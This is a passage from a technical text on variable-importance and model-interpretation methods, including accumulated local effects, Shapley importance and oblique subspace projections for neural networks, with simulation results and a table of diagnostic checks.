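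The four-observation table with f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ needs only one interval, from −1 to 1. Moving x₁ from −1 to 1 changes f by 10 when x₂ is 1 and by −2 when x₂ is −1. Averaging these differences gives 4, which corresponds to the curve 2x₁, whose variance is 4. Keeping them separate gives the curves 5x₁ and −x₁, with a total importance of 13 if both curves are zero at x₁ = 0. For x₂, the main-effect importance is 0 and the total importance is 9, but the effect size analog is just 0.

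With several intervals, the result depends on how the differences are chained. Sorting them by size within each interval is quick, but it puts all the largest differences on one curve, so any roughness in f looks like an interaction. Zhu and Apley's alternative uses a tree to connect observations with similar values of the other variables.

They tested both on 10,000 observations of four variables. The outcome depended on x₁, x₂, x₃ and an interaction between x₁ and x₂, but not on x₄. The correlation between x₂ and x₃ was 0.9. The table gives square roots of the importances for a random forest, next to the values that the true function implies.

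| Variable | True function | Sorted chains | Connected chains | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.63 | 2.17 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| x₂ | 1.63 | 2.14 | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| x₃ | 1.15 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The connected chains come close to the true values. Shapley importance uses a different scale for interactions, but it should still rank x₁ and x₂ above x₃. For the forest, it ranks x₃ first, although it ranked them correctly for a neural network trained on the same data. Zhu and Apley attribute this to Shapley importance evaluating the model at combinations of x₂ and x₃ that rarely occur, where the forest predicts poorly.

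Such extrapolation does more harm when samples are small. In another test, Zhu and Apley trained 100 neural networks, each on 200 new observations of two variables that lay close to the line x₁ = x₂ and were about equally important. The most lopsided Shapley importances were 0.69 and 0.01, while the most lopsided importances from accumulated local effects were 0.20 and 0.38.

A model of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington shows why total importance is useful. Across 17,333 hours, the working-day indicator had a main-effect importance of 0.09 but a total importance of 0.56, second only to the hour of the day. It interacted most strongly with the hour, since the morning and evening peaks disappear on non-working days.

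Each variable requires 2n evaluations of the model. On a laptop, sorted chains took less than a second per variable and connected chains two to three seconds. Permutation importance took between 10 seconds and a minute, and Shapley importance 12 to 40 minutes.

A variance has no sign, so the analyst needs the curve from step 3 to see the direction of an effect. Zhu and Apley also treat f as fixed. An analyst with a Bayesian model could repeat the calculation for every posterior draw, though the amount of computation would grow in proportion to the number of draws.

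Avoiding unrealistic inputs requires narrow intervals. For normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.999, as in the near-duplicate example, it takes about 56 intervals to make the central ones as narrow as the standard deviation of x₁ − x₂. Intervals for genotypes can't be made this narrow, because the smallest possible step is one whole copy. If two neighbouring SNPs always match, changing only one of them by a single copy creates a genotype that nobody in the data has.

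### Oblique subspace projections

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, replace each coefficient with a curve. They use the fact that a network's output is linear in its last hidden layer. For variable k, they run the network on *isolated* inputs, which keep the observed values of that variable and set all others to zero, their average. They then run it on the opposite inputs, with only variable k set to zero. Call the centred hidden features from the two runs Zₖ and Z₋ₖ. With M = I − Z₋ₖZ₋ₖ†, the contribution of variable k to the centred output **f** is

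gₖ = Zₖ(ZₖᵀMZₖ)†ZₖᵀM**f**.

The method removes from **f** and Zₖ whatever the other variables' hidden features can reproduce, then regresses what remains of **f** on what remains of Zₖ. Caicedo and colleagues add a small ridge penalty for stability. The projection is *oblique* because it removes the other variables' patterns completely, even when they overlap with those of variable k.

If the network is linear and the columns of X are linearly independent, gₖ is the effect size analog times the variable, β̃ₖxₖ. A curved effect such as x² shows up in gₖ as a curve instead of disappearing. Interactions go into a separate remainder.

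The main test used 1,000 observations of

y = |x₁| + x₂³ + exp(x₃) + sin(2x₄) + noise,

with a fifth variable that had no effect. The recovered curves had an average R² of 0.989 with the true ones, compared with 0.966 for KernelSHAP, an approximation to Shapley values, and 0.922 for integrated gradients, which add up the network's gradients between a baseline and the input. This function suits the method, because it has no interactions. The contributions together reproduced 97.5% of the variance of the network's output. Caicedo and colleagues attribute the rest to interactions, which the network must then have learned without any in the true function.

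The oblique projections did less well on real data. On nine datasets, Caicedo and colleagues compared each variable's average contribution with the change in prediction when they set that variable to its baseline. Integrated gradients matched these changes best on eight datasets, and all three methods tied on the ninth. The oblique projections did better than KernelSHAP on four datasets and worse on four.

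After calibration, computing a variable's contribution for a new input takes one run of the network and a short sum. Calibrating image networks took a median of 7 seconds with 512 units in the last hidden layer, but 14 to 25 minutes with 1,280. Calibration may be unnecessary for these networks, where the method decomposes the output by channel. If the classifier is a single linear layer and the channels are linearly independent in the calibration data, a channel's contribution is its centred activation times its output weight, which the analyst can read from the network.

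Isolated inputs are unlikely combinations of values, although Caicedo and colleagues argue that their method avoids the unlikely combinations that partial dependence plots create by setting one variable to the same value for everyone. With 30 independent standardized variables, a typical observation lies about 5.5 units from the average, while a typical isolated input lies about one unit away. Isolated inputs also separate variables that nearly duplicate each other. The curves therefore depend on how the network behaves where there may have been little training data.

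The projection can also fail when there are too few observations. If the other variables' hidden features can reproduce any centred list of n numbers, M**f** is zero and nothing remains for variable k. This is the wide-table problem in the hidden layer. Caicedo and colleagues reply that hidden features usually vary in far fewer directions than there are units, which can be checked by computing the singular values of Z₋ₖ.

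Separating pairwise interactions requires another projection for each pair of variables. Märtens and Yau avoid these projections by building the separation into the network and constraining each part during training. In their test, a fixed penalty alone failed to enforce the constraints, so they combined it with a multiplier that adjusted during training.

### Which check for which failure

| Failure | Check that exposes it | Summary that avoids it |
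|---|---|---|
| Curvature cancels in a variable's coefficient | Residual regressed on squares; refitting on separate ranges | Accumulated-effects curve or oblique projection |
| Interactions cancel | Residual regressed on products; spread of individual changes | Local GOALS scores or total importance from connected chains |
| Exact fit in a wide table | Fidelity on new inputs | Surrogate fitted at many more inputs than variables |
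| Near-duplicate variables | Singular values and each pattern's share of the coefficients | One combined effect for the duplicates |
| An unused variable gets a coefficient | Changing that variable alone | GOALS or accumulated local effects |
| Coefficients depend on the population | Refitting with other weights | Separate surrogates for separate groups |
| Posterior too narrow for the population | Resampling rows with their fitted values | Intervals that combine resampling with posterior draws |
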